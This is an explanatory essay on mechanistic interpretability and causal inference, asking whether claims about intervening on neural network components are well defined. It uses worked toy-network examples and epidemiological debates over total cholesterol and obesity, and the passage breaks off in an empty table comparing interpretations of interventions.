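# Whether interventional causal claims about neural network components are well defined without a causal model

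## What it means to intervene on part of a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network contribute to its outputs, and by what steps. A network's builders specify how it learns but not what it learns, so they have to find out afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier wave of research that flourished between 2016 and 2019. Researchers trained small classifiers ("probes") to read facts such as a word's grammatical category off a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but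 that would be no evidence that the pond represents the word.

Researchers therefore began to change something inside a network while it runs, watch the output, and report the result in causal language. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) dates the wider popularity of this practice to 2020, when Vig and colleagues proposed a way to score single neurons and attention heads by their causal importance.

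A typical claim of this kind is "this attention head makes the model pick the right name". An attention head is a part of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all recent language models, and it carries information from earlier words in a text to later ones. In the sentence "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to", for example, the right name is "Anna". The claim leaves out what the experimenter did to the head, on which sentences, and how much the output had to change. It also suggests more than that the output changed, for instance that the head's function is to find names. Researchers disagree about whether such a claim can be true or false before someone has chosen a set of causal variables, and much of the disagreement arises because the same sentence can mean different things.

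### A network small enough to work by hand

A network computes in steps. Each unit takes in some numbers, applies a fixed rule to them, and holds the result (its activation) for later units to use. One complete run from input to output is a forward pass. The following network has two inputs, x1 and x2, two inner units, a and b, and an output y:

- a = max(0, 2·x1 − x2)
- b = max(0, 4·x2 − a)
- y = a + 2·b

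The expression max(0, …) turns negative results into zero, as many real networks do. On the input (2, 1), unit a takes the value 4 − 1 = 3, unit b takes the value 4 − 3 = 1, and the output is 3 + 2 = 5. If we run the network again on the same input but set a to 0, the rules for b and the output stay the same but use the new value of a. So b becomes 4, and the output becomes 8.

A researcher intervenes on part of a network by overwriting a component's value during a run and computing the rest of the run from the new value. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example. On the input [0, 1], the inner units of a small true-or-false network take the values −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which counts as "false". Overwriting the first unit with 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which counts as "true" because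 it is above zero. The procedure is the same in a large model, although the overwritten component may be an attention head or the output of a whole layer, and the rest of the run takes much more arithmetic.

Some further edits to the network above give these results:

| Input | Edit | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | none | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | a set to 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| (2, 1) | a set to 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
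| (2, 1) | a set to 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| (2, 1) | a set to 0, b held at 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | none | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | a set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | a set to 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The claim "unit a pushes the output up" can't be checked by hand until someone specifies the input and the replacement value. On input (2, 1), setting a to 0 raises the output by 3, but on (1, 0) the same edit lowers the output by 2. Setting a to 5 on (2, 1) doesn't change the output, because b falls by just enough to cancel the gain. Anyone can check these three results by hand.

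Even then, "effect" can mean more than one thing. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of an edit as the change in the output when everything downstream can respond, and the direct effect as the change when the experimenter holds all other components at their undisturbed values. Setting a to 0 on (2, 1) has a total effect of +3 and a direct effect of −3.

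Setting a to 0 is an ablation, the simplest kind of edit. An ablation removes a component's contribution by overwriting its activation with zero, an average over many inputs, or a value from another input, and the result can depend on which replacement researchers use. When the replacement is the component's value on another input, researchers also call the edit an interchange intervention or activation patching. For example, a is 2 on (1, 0), so setting a to 2 on (2, 1) is an interchange intervention.

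Patching experiments often report a recovery score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines it as the patched output minus the corrupted output, divided by the clean output minus the corrupted output, with the result limited to the range 0 to 1. For example, the clean input (2, 1) gives output 5, and the corrupted input (1, 0) gives output 2. Copying a = 3 from the clean run into the corrupted run gives output 3, so the recovery score is (3 − 2)/(5 − 2), or one third. In the name task, the output would be the model's margin for the right name over the wrong one.

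A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) sets the strict requirement that the subset reproduce the network's input-output behaviour on its own.

### Causal models and the do-operation

Interpretability researchers borrowed the formal language for these experiments from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; inner variables; a function for each inner variable that computes its value from those of its direct causes; and a probability distribution over the background variables. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to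 its effect gives the causal graph.

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. The arrows into X disappear because nothing inside the model determines X any longer, and the arrows out of X stay. The edit to the small network was do(a = 0), which replaces the function for a with the constant 0 and keeps the functions for b and y.

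Two networks can compute the same values on every input and still respond differently to a do-operation. Substituting the rule for a into the rule for b turns the second line into b = max(0, 4·x2 − max(0, 2·x1 − x2)). The rewritten network gives the same a, b and y as the original on every input, so no record of ordinary runs could distinguish them. But b no longer depends on a, so do(a = 0) on (2, 1) now yields y = 2 instead of 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the point with two systems of linear equations that fit the same observations but give different results under an intervention.

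The same encyclopedia entry lists the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for using a manipulation of X to test whether X causes Y. The manipulation alone must set X, overriding X's usual causes. It must affect Y only through X, so giving patients a pill doesn't properly test the drug if they recover because they expect the pill to work. It must not result from something that affects Y by another route, as it would if doctors gave the drug only to patients who were already about to recover. And it must leave unchanged any causes of Y that are not on the path through X.

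For a single unit, the software nearly guarantees all of these conditions. Writing 0 into a cuts it off from the inputs, changes nothing else directly, and can affect y only through the rules that use a. Independence can fail when an experimenter compares many inputs and chooses each replacement value by looking at the prompt, because the prompt then affects the output through the chosen value as well as through the rest of the network. Philosophers also disagree about whether an intervention must be possible, in some sense, for the causal claim to be true. That question hardly arises here, because a computer can store −1 in a, a value that no input would produce, and the output on (2, 1) is then 9. How much such a result reveals about how the network normally works is a separate question.

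Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and the answer for the small network differs at each level. Suppose (2, 1) and (1, 0) are the only inputs and occur equally often.

- *Association* concerns what goes with what. When a is 3 the output is 5, and when a is 2 the output is 2, so a higher a goes with a higher output.
- *Intervention* concerns what happens when somebody sets a. Under do(a = 3) the outputs are 5 and 3, and under do(a = 2) they are 6 and 2. Both average 4, so the average effect is zero.
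- *Counterfactual* questions concern a particular run. On (2, 1), where a was 3 and the output was 5, the output would have been 6 had a been 2.

An observer would report a strong positive relation, but an experimenter who looked only at averages would report none, because *a* has opposite effects for the two inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from one level almost always leave questions at a higher level open.

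*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the levels to a model's refusal of harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable there. If an edit to the layer changes the refusal rate, that supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong for a stated edit on a stated prompt, because a researcher can run the same network on the same prompt repeatedly, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. Their own worked example allows the conclusion that, for one forward pass, a given intervention would have caused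 refusal. Their caution is more justified when the claim is about a concept or extends to other prompts.

### The network as its own causal model

Causal claims about a network's components need a causal model to be well defined, and every network comes with one. Its computation graph, which records what feeds into what, is a causal graph, and its weights supply the functions. McGrath and colleagues title a section "the compute graph is the causal graph" and add that researchers know this model with complete certainty, down to the individual parameters. The situation in medicine or economics is close to the reverse. *Look Before You Leap* (2023) describes treating the computation graph this way as standard for causal analysis of machine-learning models. Bareinboim and colleagues remark about science in general that someone who has the mechanisms can read off any causal information by simulating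 them.

One objection to this answer is that a neural network is not a causal model in Pearl's sense. The standard definition includes a probability distribution over background variables, but a forward pass is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same activations. According to the objection, without random disturbances there is no well-formed causal model at the level of the network, and so nothing for do(X = x) to operate on.

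But the definition requires less than this, because it puts the randomness in the background variables and makes every function deterministic. Asiaee writes a network as a causal model whose only background variable is the input. The input and the edit then determine everything else, so chance enters only when the experimenter samples inputs or edits. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) leaves out probability altogether. Its causal models consist of variables with a mechanism for each, and feeding in a particular input counts as another intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise defines a causal effect in deterministic settings as the difference between two values of Y in fixed circumstances. For networks that do involve chance, such as diffusion models, McGrath and colleagues add background variables for the noise.

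The reply works because no row of the table above needed a probability. The averages did, but only because we had to decide how often each input occurs. That decision matters, because if (1, 0) were the more common input, raising a from 2 to 3 would raise the output on average. Asiaee therefore wants every reported score to come with a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. Stating the distribution makes the question precise, but doesn't supply a causal structure that the network lacked.

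### Edit claims, feature claims and structure claims

The sentence about the attention head can express an *edit claim*: replacing the head's activation on one specified prompt with its value on another changes the margin between the two names by a specified amount. This claim is either true or false, and we can find out which by running the network. The same is true of a claim about the average change over a stated set of prompts, though testing only some of them introduces sampling error.

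It can also express a *feature claim*, for instance that changing what the model represents about who received the bag changes the output. A feature claim names a property without specifying how to change it. Suppose we call a + b the "total activity" of the small network and ask how raising it from 4 to 5 affects the output on the input (2, 1). Adding 1 to a while holding b fixed gives an output of 6, and adding 1 to b while holding a fixed gives 7. The computation graph determines both outputs, but it does not single out either as *the* effect of raising total activity.

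A *structure claim* goes further and attributes a causal graph or an algorithm to the network, such as one that finds the name that occurs twice and rules it out. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents each such algorithm as a separate deterministic causal model, with inner nodes for the intermediate results. The claim then depends on whether this smaller model matches the network, and more than one may match. For inputs close to (2, 1), the output of the small network equals 9·x2 − 2·x1. One algorithm for this output computes 9·x2, computes 2·x1, and subtracts. No unit holds either product, but both can be recovered from the activations, because 2·x1 equals (5a + b)/4 and 9·x2 equals 9(a + b)/4. If we set a to 1 and b to 3, the first quantity drops from 4 to 2, the second stays at 9, and the network outputs 7, the same result the algorithm gives for those values. The network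 therefore passes this test for an algorithm whose steps appear nowhere in its program. Whether it thereby *runs* the algorithm depends on which ways of re-expressing activations one accepts. That question belongs to the theory of causal abstraction, which relates detailed causal models to simpler ones.

A cautious researcher could stop at claims about edits, but few researchers want to. Mueller and colleagues point out that the full computation graph is too large to interpret directly, so researchers look for a smaller graph, and there are many ways to group components into its nodes. Geiger and colleagues grant that all the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, already known. They think the crucial question is when a transparent algorithm counts as a faithful interpretation of those facts. McGrath and colleagues are certain about the causal model, but concede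 that its parameters have no obvious meaning and that the correct unit of analysis remains unclear.

So the dispute over whether interventional claims are well defined is about features and structures, for which the network's own graph is not enough to define an intervention. Asiaee's treatment of abstraction claims shows that two maps are also needed, one from the network's activations to the explanation's variables and another that turns each intervention on those variables into an edit. The method that proposes the explanation has to supply both maps, and an experiment tests them together with the explanation.

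## Total cholesterol and obesity: causes that can be changed in more than one way

Raising the "total activity" of the small network by 1 gave an output of 6 or 7, depending on which unit's activity rose. Total cholesterol is a well-known medical example of the same difficulty. Blood carries cholesterol in two main kinds of particle, LDL and HDL. In the simple version of the case, total cholesterol is the sum of the two. High LDL promotes heart disease, and high HDL protects against it.

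Suppose, with invented figures, that each extra unit of LDL raises a patient's risk of heart disease by 0.2 percentage points and each extra unit of HDL lowers it by 0.3. A diet that raises total cholesterol by 10 entirely through LDL raises the risk by 2 points. A diet that does so entirely through HDL lowers the risk by 3 points, and one that splits the increase equally lowers it by half a point. "Raise total cholesterol by 10" describes all three diets, so there is no single effect on risk that it refers to.

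Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call a manipulation ambiguous when the value of the manipulated variable leaves open the values of the underlying variables that do the causal work. In their hypothetical example HDL and LDL each have two levels, and the probabilities are as follows (the population shares follow from their figures):

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
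|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

The rate of heart disease in the whole population is about 48%. A drug that gives everyone a medium total with high HDL and low LDL would cut it to 10%, while a drug that gives everyone the same total with low HDL and high LDL would raise it to 80%. Among people who already have a medium total, the rate is 61%, which neither drug would produce.

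Spirtes and Scheines consider several ways to answer what effect setting total cholesterol to medium would have. A researcher could report both values, assign probabilities to the underlying levels and average over them, or say "can't tell". They call it misleading to give a single figure without warning that other figures were possible, which is what a randomised trial of one drug would do. Randomisation protects the trial against confounding, but the data would not show that a different drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have the opposite effect on the outcome.

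They then change the probabilities so that heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a probability of 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it is medium and 0.8 when it is high. Both drugs now lead to a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so the effect on heart disease is determinate. The effect on another illness in the example remains ambiguous because that illness depends only on HDL, with a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low. A manipulation of total cholesterol can therefore be well defined for one outcome but not for another. Which outcomes it is well defined for depends on how the body works, and wording the question more carefully would not change that.

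Overlooking the ambiguity can also produce a definite but false answer. In the original example, algorithms that infer causes from data and assume that every manipulation is unambiguous return the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the second illness, even though changing the total through HDL does affect it. When the algorithms are modified to allow for ambiguity, they return "can't tell" instead.

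### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have long disputed a similar question about body weight. In many studies, researchers compare the death rates of people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) and report that obesity shortens life. In *Does obesity shorten life?*, Hernán and Taubman (2008) object that these researchers do not say which interventions on BMI they are comparing. A person could reach a BMI of 20 through exercise, diet or surgery, and might live longer by one route than by another. "How long this person would have lived with a BMI of 20" then has no definite value. Hernán still lists the effect of obesity on mortality among the causal questions that people take for granted but that aren't good scientific questions. A complete question would be about a specific intervention, such as an hour of exercise a day or a particular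 diet.

On this side of the dispute, an intervention is well defined when its description is specific enough that all the remaining ways of carrying it out lead to the same or nearly the same outcome. The intervention need not be feasible. In *Authors' Reply to*, their response to a letter from VanderWeele and others, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) accept that the approach does not logically require feasible interventions, but complain that its notion of an intervention is entirely unclear. They have a point, since "an hour of exercise a day" leaves open whether the person swims or runs. No description settles every such detail, so researchers need to know which details affect the outcome, and they can learn that only by studying causes. In *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, the same three critics also warn that high blood pressure and inherited gene variants could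 no longer count as causes if obesity cannot.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that Hernán and Taubman confuse a state with the means of bringing it about. In his notation, do(obesity = x) means the smallest hypothetical change that makes obesity equal to x and leaves everything else intact, including the bodily processes that respond to obesity. Diet and exercise don't appear in this definition. For Pearl, an effect is well defined when the causal model assigns it one value, whether or not anyone could carry out the change.

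His examples make the reply persuasive. We can't change the pressure in a tyre without changing the amount of gas, its temperature or its volume, but we still say that tyre pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Every way of lowering blood pressure has side effects, so by Hernán and Taubman's criterion blood pressure would have no well-defined effect on any organ, and it would be hard to explain why doctors measure it. Researchers may be able to vary cigarette advertising but not smoking itself, yet they still want to know the effect of smoking because it reflects a stable biological fact that they can carry over to another country, whereas the effect of advertising depends on local habits.

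*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) distinguishes the problem with total cholesterol from side effects, which all these examples involve. Exercise may lengthen life in ways unrelated to weight, so an exercise trial can give a different result from a diet trial even if obesity itself has one consistent effect. Researchers can sometimes remove this bias, for instance by subtracting the effect exercise has on mortality when weight stays the same. With total cholesterol, even an intervention without side effects has to work through LDL, HDL or both. Statistical adjustment doesn't help either, because holding LDL fixed while changing the total means intervening on HDL.

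Pearl and Hernán disagree about whether a cause needs a named manipulation, but on either view total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease in the first example. Pearl says that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall "red or blue", yields a range of values instead of a unique one. "Bring total cholesterol to medium" is such an action because it means "high HDL and low LDL, or the reverse", so its effect on heart disease is 0.1 or 0.8. Pearl also grants that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a list of many factors would describe obesity better. Replacing BMI with such a list is much the same remedy as replacing total cholesterol with LDL and HDL.

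VanderWeele (2018) proposes a middle position, in which a hypothetical intervention is well defined when the value x, the state of the rest of the universe and the laws of nature together entail the outcome or its probabilities. For total cholesterol, the state of the rest of the universe would have to include the LDL level, which together with the total determines the HDL level. This definition correctly identifies the missing information, but someone still has to specify it.

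It is unclear whether obesity is more like blood pressure or total cholesterol. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2016), in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology*, ask whether people who have hypothetically lost weight lost it from the waist, the hips or both, and say current evidence suggests that the consequences differ. If so, BMI has the same problem as total cholesterol, and Pearl's reply doesn't solve it, although his more detailed list of factors might. Dong finds nothing in Hernán and Taubman's discussion to show that obesity itself has an inconsistent effect, and leaves the matter to physiology.

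*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* (2023) quotes a suggestion by Yanovski and colleagues to randomly assign people to several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms. If all of them improve health to a similar degree, the weight loss itself may be the cause. Comparing Spirtes and Scheines's two drugs in the same way would give 0.1 and 0.8 in their first example, and 0.3 for both drugs in their second. Similar results from two treatments are still limited evidence, since a third might have a different effect.

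### When the cause is made of other variables

An intervention is also hard to define on a variable composed of other variables. Suppose we draw total cholesterol as a node with arrows from HDL and LDL, and let heart disease depend on those two. Taken literally, do(total = medium) leaves HDL and LDL unchanged, so heart disease would not change either, and the "total" would no longer equal the sum of HDL and LDL. Spirtes and Scheines therefore draw the arrows into total cholesterol in bold to show that they stand for a definition, not a causal process.

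Manipulating total cholesterol also violates Woodward's condition that a manipulation of X affect Y only through X, because nobody can change total cholesterol without changing HDL or LDL, and each has its own effect on the heart.

Baumgartner (2009), in *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism*, turns this into a general objection. He writes about the mind, but his argument covers any property that supervenes on others, meaning that it cannot differ unless they do. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, X causes Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, only if someone can intervene on X with respect to Y, and Y can change while all variables in the set that are not on a path from X to Y stay fixed. A whole cannot change while its parts stay fixed, so if the set contains both, the whole causes nothing that its parts cause.

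Older versions of this argument assumed that the physical parts are sufficient to produce the effect, and that effects rarely have two sufficient causes. Baumgartner's version assumes only that the parts are among the causes. His conclusion is hard to accept for Spirtes and Scheines's second example, where the total alone determines the risk of heart disease and a doctor could use it to choose a treatment. It would also rule out most feature claims about neural networks, because a feature such as grammatical number, if the network represents it, is a function of the activations of many units.

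Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, answers that such arguments are mistaken because an experimenter testing the whole should not hold its parts fixed. Dong notes that the definition of an intervention changes accordingly, so that a path through the parts is no longer forbidden. A treatment can therefore count as an intervention on total cholesterol if it works by changing LDL, but not if it also protects the heart by another route, such as making the patient exercise.

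The amendment seems right, because changing some of the parts is the only way to change the whole. But philosophers haven't settled the matter. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) develop what they consider the strongest version of the exclusion argument so far and propose a new way around it. Even if the amendment succeeds, the ambiguity remains. In Spirtes and Scheines's first example, both drugs now count as proper interventions on total cholesterol, but they still lead to different results, 0.1 and 0.8. We can speak of *the* effect of the total only if every permitted way of changing it has the same result.

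### Features of a network as totals

Reber (2026), in *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, applies the epidemiologists' dispute to interpretability. Reber argues that causal inference presupposes well-defined variables and cannot supply or validate them. When a researcher claims that an attention head causes a model to be truthful, Reber asks what the intervention is and where the boundaries of "truthfulness" lie. Helpfulness, for example, is a different variable from helpfulness without added legal risk for the provider. Reber writes that "granularity is not validity", so being able to edit a network in very fine detail doesn't answer these questions.

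Reber recommends that researchers describe each variable in plain language, have a language model judge whether a text exhibits it, have people check a sample of the judgements, and publish the whole labelling procedure. A reader asked whether unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm looks for patterns without labels, could avoid the subjective choice. Another commenter replied that the choice then moves to the data and the algorithm. Reber agreed, since such methods still need an input representation and some constraint, such as a measure of distance. But Reber doesn't think this invalidates interpretability, as long as researchers disclose the subjective part of their modelling.

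The argument is strong against feature claims but weaker against edit claims, which need no theory of truthfulness. Even for features, "irreducibly subjective" overstates the case. People choose whether to study total cholesterol, but LDL and HDL affect the heart differently regardless of that choice.

Careful labelling would not have exposed the problem with total cholesterol, which laboratories can measure precisely and without disagreement. Similarly, every human judge might rate two rewritten answers as equally helpful, one because it is longer and the other because it is more accurate, and a later stage of the network could still respond to them differently. Reber describes a related difficulty from joint work on reward models, networks that score other models' answers. To measure how an attribute affected the score, the researchers had a language model rewrite texts to change that attribute,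 but the rewrites introduced a systematic bias, which they corrected for by rewriting each text twice. In Dong's terms, this bias is a side effect of the intervention, which researchers can reduce, and it is separate from the question of what the attribute consists of.

An invented network with two inner units, h1 and h2, lets us state the composition problem exactly. The feature is the sum S = h1 + h2, and the output is y = h1. What happens to y if we raise S by 2 and change nothing else?

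If we add 2 to h1, y rises by 2. If we add 2 to h2, y doesn't change. We could also add 10 to h1 and subtract 8 from h2, which raises y by 10. Edits that raise S by 2 can therefore change y by any amount, whereas total cholesterol allowed only two effects. Pearl's idea of a minimal intervention suggests choosing the smallest edit, with size measured as the straight-line distance between the old and new activations. The smallest edit that raises S by 2 adds 1 to each unit, so y rises by 1.

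If h2 is now stored at a third of its former size and every later weight applied to it is tripled, the network gives the same output as before on every input. S is now h1 plus three times the stored value of h2, so changing that stored value moves S three times as far as an equal change to h1. The smallest edit to the stored numbers that raises S by 2 adds 0.2 to h1 and 0.6 to the stored value of h2 (0.2 + 3 × 0.6 = 2), and it raises the output by only 0.2.

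| How S rises by 2 | Change in h1 | Change in h2, in original units | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 held fixed | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| h2 held fixed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smallest edit, original network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest edit, h2 stored at a third | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

More generally, if the network stores h2 at 1/c of its size, the smallest edit raises y by 2/(1 + c²). By choosing c, we can get any answer between 0 and 2 without changing the network's behaviour. "Change S and nothing else" therefore depends on our coordinates, meaning the numbers and units we use to describe the activations. Every row of the table is a correct edit claim, and the rows disagree only if we read each one as the effect of S.

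We could use the units that a trained network comes with, but these are often arbitrary. If a neuron computes max(0, …), like those in the small network of the previous section, dividing all its incoming weights by three divides its activation by three, and multiplying its outgoing weights by three cancels the change exactly. Two networks that behave identically can therefore differ in the scale of their activations, and it would be odd if S had a larger effect in one than in the other.

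Measuring each unit's change relative to its normal variation makes the result depend on the inputs instead of on storage. If h1 and h2 vary independently and equally across the inputs, the smallest edit raises y by 1 in both versions of the network. If h2 varies three times as much as h1, the smallest edit raises y by 0.2 in both. This convention may be sensible, but a researcher has to state it with the result. The same applies to methods that learn from data which direction in activation space to edit.

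How S is changed doesn't matter if the output depends on S alone. With y = 3S, every edit that raises S by 2 raises y by 6, in any units, just as both drugs led to the same risk when heart disease depended only on total cholesterol. Researchers can check for this agreement in a real network by changing a feature in several ways and comparing the outputs. But before they can treat a disagreement as evidence against a causal model, they have to decide which of those edits were interventions on the feature. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* that this decision determines whether an experiment can refute a causal model, including one with total cholesterol as a variable.

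## A two-variable experiment on what counts as an intervention

Jørgensen and colleagues introduce the problem with an invented conversation. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, both normally distributed with mean 0. A has variance 1, B has variance 2, and their covariance is 1, so high values of A tend to go with high values of B. Omar is sure that no third factor influences both, but he doesn't know whether A causes B or B causes A.

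His measurements can't settle the question, because two causal models fit them equally well. If A causes B, A has variance 1, and B equals A plus independent noise of variance 1. If B causes A, B has variance 2, and A equals half of B plus independent noise of variance 0.5. Both models give A a variance of 1, B a variance of 2, and a covariance of 1.

The models give different results for do(B = 5). If A causes B, A keeps its mean of 0 and variance of 1. If B causes A, A equals 5/2 plus the noise, so its mean becomes 2.5 and its variance becomes 0.5.

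Omar's colleague Sofia is certain that A causes B, so she tells him to set B to 5 and predicts that A will stay as it was. Omar does something to the system, but afterwards B varies around 0 with variance 7, so he hasn't set it to 5. After his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1, which is not what Sofia predicted. She tells him that he intervened on A as well and must change only B. After his third attempt, B is always 5 and A has mean 0 and variance 1, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

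The final result doesn't support her claim, because she would have rejected any other result. She accepts an attempt as do(B = 5) only if A keeps its old distribution, which is what she predicted. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that her claim has become a mathematical truth. If Omar makes B equal 5 without changing the distribution of A, then the distribution of A won't have changed, whichever variable causes the other.

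Someone who believes that B causes A could defend that model in the same way:

| Result | What Omar did, if A causes B | What Omar did, if B causes A |
|---|---|---|
| B is 5; A has mean 0 and variance 1 | do(B = 5) | set B to 5 and also changed A's rule |
| B is 5; A has mean 2.5 and variance 0.5 | set B to 5 and also changed A's rule | do(B = 5) |
| B is 5; A is 1 | set both | set both |

Sofia could be right that Omar disturbed A, since experimenters often disturb more than they mean to. But her only evidence for this is the result that was supposed to test her model.

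### Actions and interventions

Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish four things that people tend to conflate when they talk about causes. An *action* is anything a person might do to the system, including leaving it alone, and each action produces its own distribution of data. A *representation* turns the raw data into the variables of interest, for example by adding LDL and HDL to get total cholesterol. A *causal model* predicts how these variables behave under each of its interventions. An *interpretation* assigns to each action the interventions in the model that it carries out, if any.

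A model is interventionally valid under a given interpretation if its predictions are correct for every action that the interpretation links to an intervention. A model can therefore be valid under one interpretation but not another, and we can't tell from a failed prediction whether the model or the interpretation is wrong.

They show that, as long as every action changes the distribution of the variables, we can find a causal model and match each action to an intervention in it that reproduces the result exactly. The intervention may be on all the variables at once. They show this without assuming that the world itself is a causal model. With more than one variable, several different models can reproduce the same results, so finding a causal graph that fits a set of experimental results after the fact is no great achievement.

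A natural interpretation is that an action carries out do(B = 5) if and only if it satisfies the mathematical definition of do(B = 5). The action must then make B equal 5, leave every other variable's dependence on its direct causes as the model describes it, and create no dependencies that the graph lacks. Together, these requirements determine the whole joint distribution, and it is the one the model predicts, even though each requirement seems only to restate what "intervention" means. Under this interpretation, an action therefore counts as do(B = 5) exactly when the model's prediction comes true.

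Jørgensen and colleagues call this interpretation circular. It implies that every causal model that fits the passive observations also passes every interventional test, so experiments can't refute any of these models. Both of Omar's models are valid under this interpretation, although their arrows point in opposite directions.

### Why sensible conditions lead back to the circle

A better interpretation might avoid this result. Jørgensen and colleagues take it for granted that an action can't count as do(B = 5) unless it makes B equal 5, and they consider four further conditions:

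- **D1.** If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention. Omar's last attempt looks just like do(B = 5) in Sofia's model, so it counts as do(B = 5).
- **D2.** One action can't count as two interventions that have different predicted results. If Omar's attempt with A at 1 and B at 5 counts as setting both variables, it doesn't also count as setting B alone.
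- **D3.** Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has put on the list. Sofia can't change what Omar did to B by deciding to consider interventions on A too.
- **D4.** An action that creates a dependence between variables where the graph has none doesn't count as an intervention at all.

D1 to D4 each sound reasonable, but they can't all hold without circularity. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that any interpretation satisfying all four agrees with the circular one for every action that changes the distribution.

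To prove this, suppose an action changes the distribution and counts as some intervention d. By D4, the result fits the model's graph, so the model contains an intervention b, possibly on every variable at once, for which it predicts exactly this result. If b isn't already on the researcher's list, we can add it. By D1, the action counts as b, and by D3 it still counts as d. By D2, the model must then predict the same result for b and d. So the model's prediction for d matched what happened, and the action can't have refuted the model.

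In the conversation, b is do(A = 1, B = 5). Once Sofia can describe Omar's attempt this way, D2 rules out also treating it as a failed test of do(B = 5). The four conditions therefore protect her model even if she is open-minded and honest.

### Giving up a condition

An interpretation that allows refutation must drop at least one of these conditions. Dropping D4 alone doesn't make refutation possible for two correlated variables. Any model of them already has an arrow between them, so no action can create a dependence that the graph lacks. Jørgensen and colleagues construct an interpretation that drops only D3, but they don't expect it to be useful in itself. They focus mostly on D1 and D2.

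They can give up D1 by accepting only *perfect* interventions, which cut a variable off completely from its causes. If an action changes A and B then depends on A in some new way, we can no longer explain the result by saying that the action also altered the rule for B. The action counts as an intervention on A, and the model has to predict B correctly.

Their example is total cholesterol, the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL and HDL vary independently with mean 0 and variance 1, and a heart disease score equals twice LDL minus HDL, plus noise of variance 1. (The numbers are stylised, so cholesterol can be negative.) In passive data, the average score at a given level of total cholesterol is half that level, so a model in which total cholesterol causes heart disease predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5. But an action that raises average LDL by 1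 also raises average total cholesterol by 1, and it raises the average score by 2. Heart disease still varies with total cholesterol afterwards, so the action counts as a perfect intervention on total cholesterol alone, and it refutes the model.

The experimenters need not know that total cholesterol consists of LDL and HDL. They need only the distributions of total cholesterol and heart disease.

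Under the circular interpretation, the experiment would not have refuted the same model. Raising LDL alone changes how heart disease depends on total cholesterol, so a defender could say that the experimenters had intervened on heart disease too. Raising LDL and HDL by 0.5 each would still count as an intervention on total cholesterol, because the score then rises by 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, as predicted. The only way of dividing the increase that counts is therefore the one that makes the model's prediction correct.

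The alternative is to give up D2. On what Jørgensen and colleagues call the single-node interpretation, an action counts as do(B = 5) if it makes B equal 5 and B would not have behaved that way otherwise, no matter what the action does to A. Sofia can no longer use her excuse. When total cholesterol and heart disease are the only variables, neither direction of causation is correct under this interpretation with these actions. An action that raises average LDL by 0.5 raises the heart disease score by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5. It therefore counts as an intervention on heart disease as well, but the reversed model, in which heart disease causes total cholesterol, predicts that total cholesterol rises by only one sixth.

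Both interpretations have a price, and we can see it by returning to Omar. Suppose that A really does cause B, and that each model makes predictions for every intervention on A, on B and on both. The definitions then give these verdicts:

| Result of the action | Circular | Perfect interventions only | Single-node |
|---|---|---|---|
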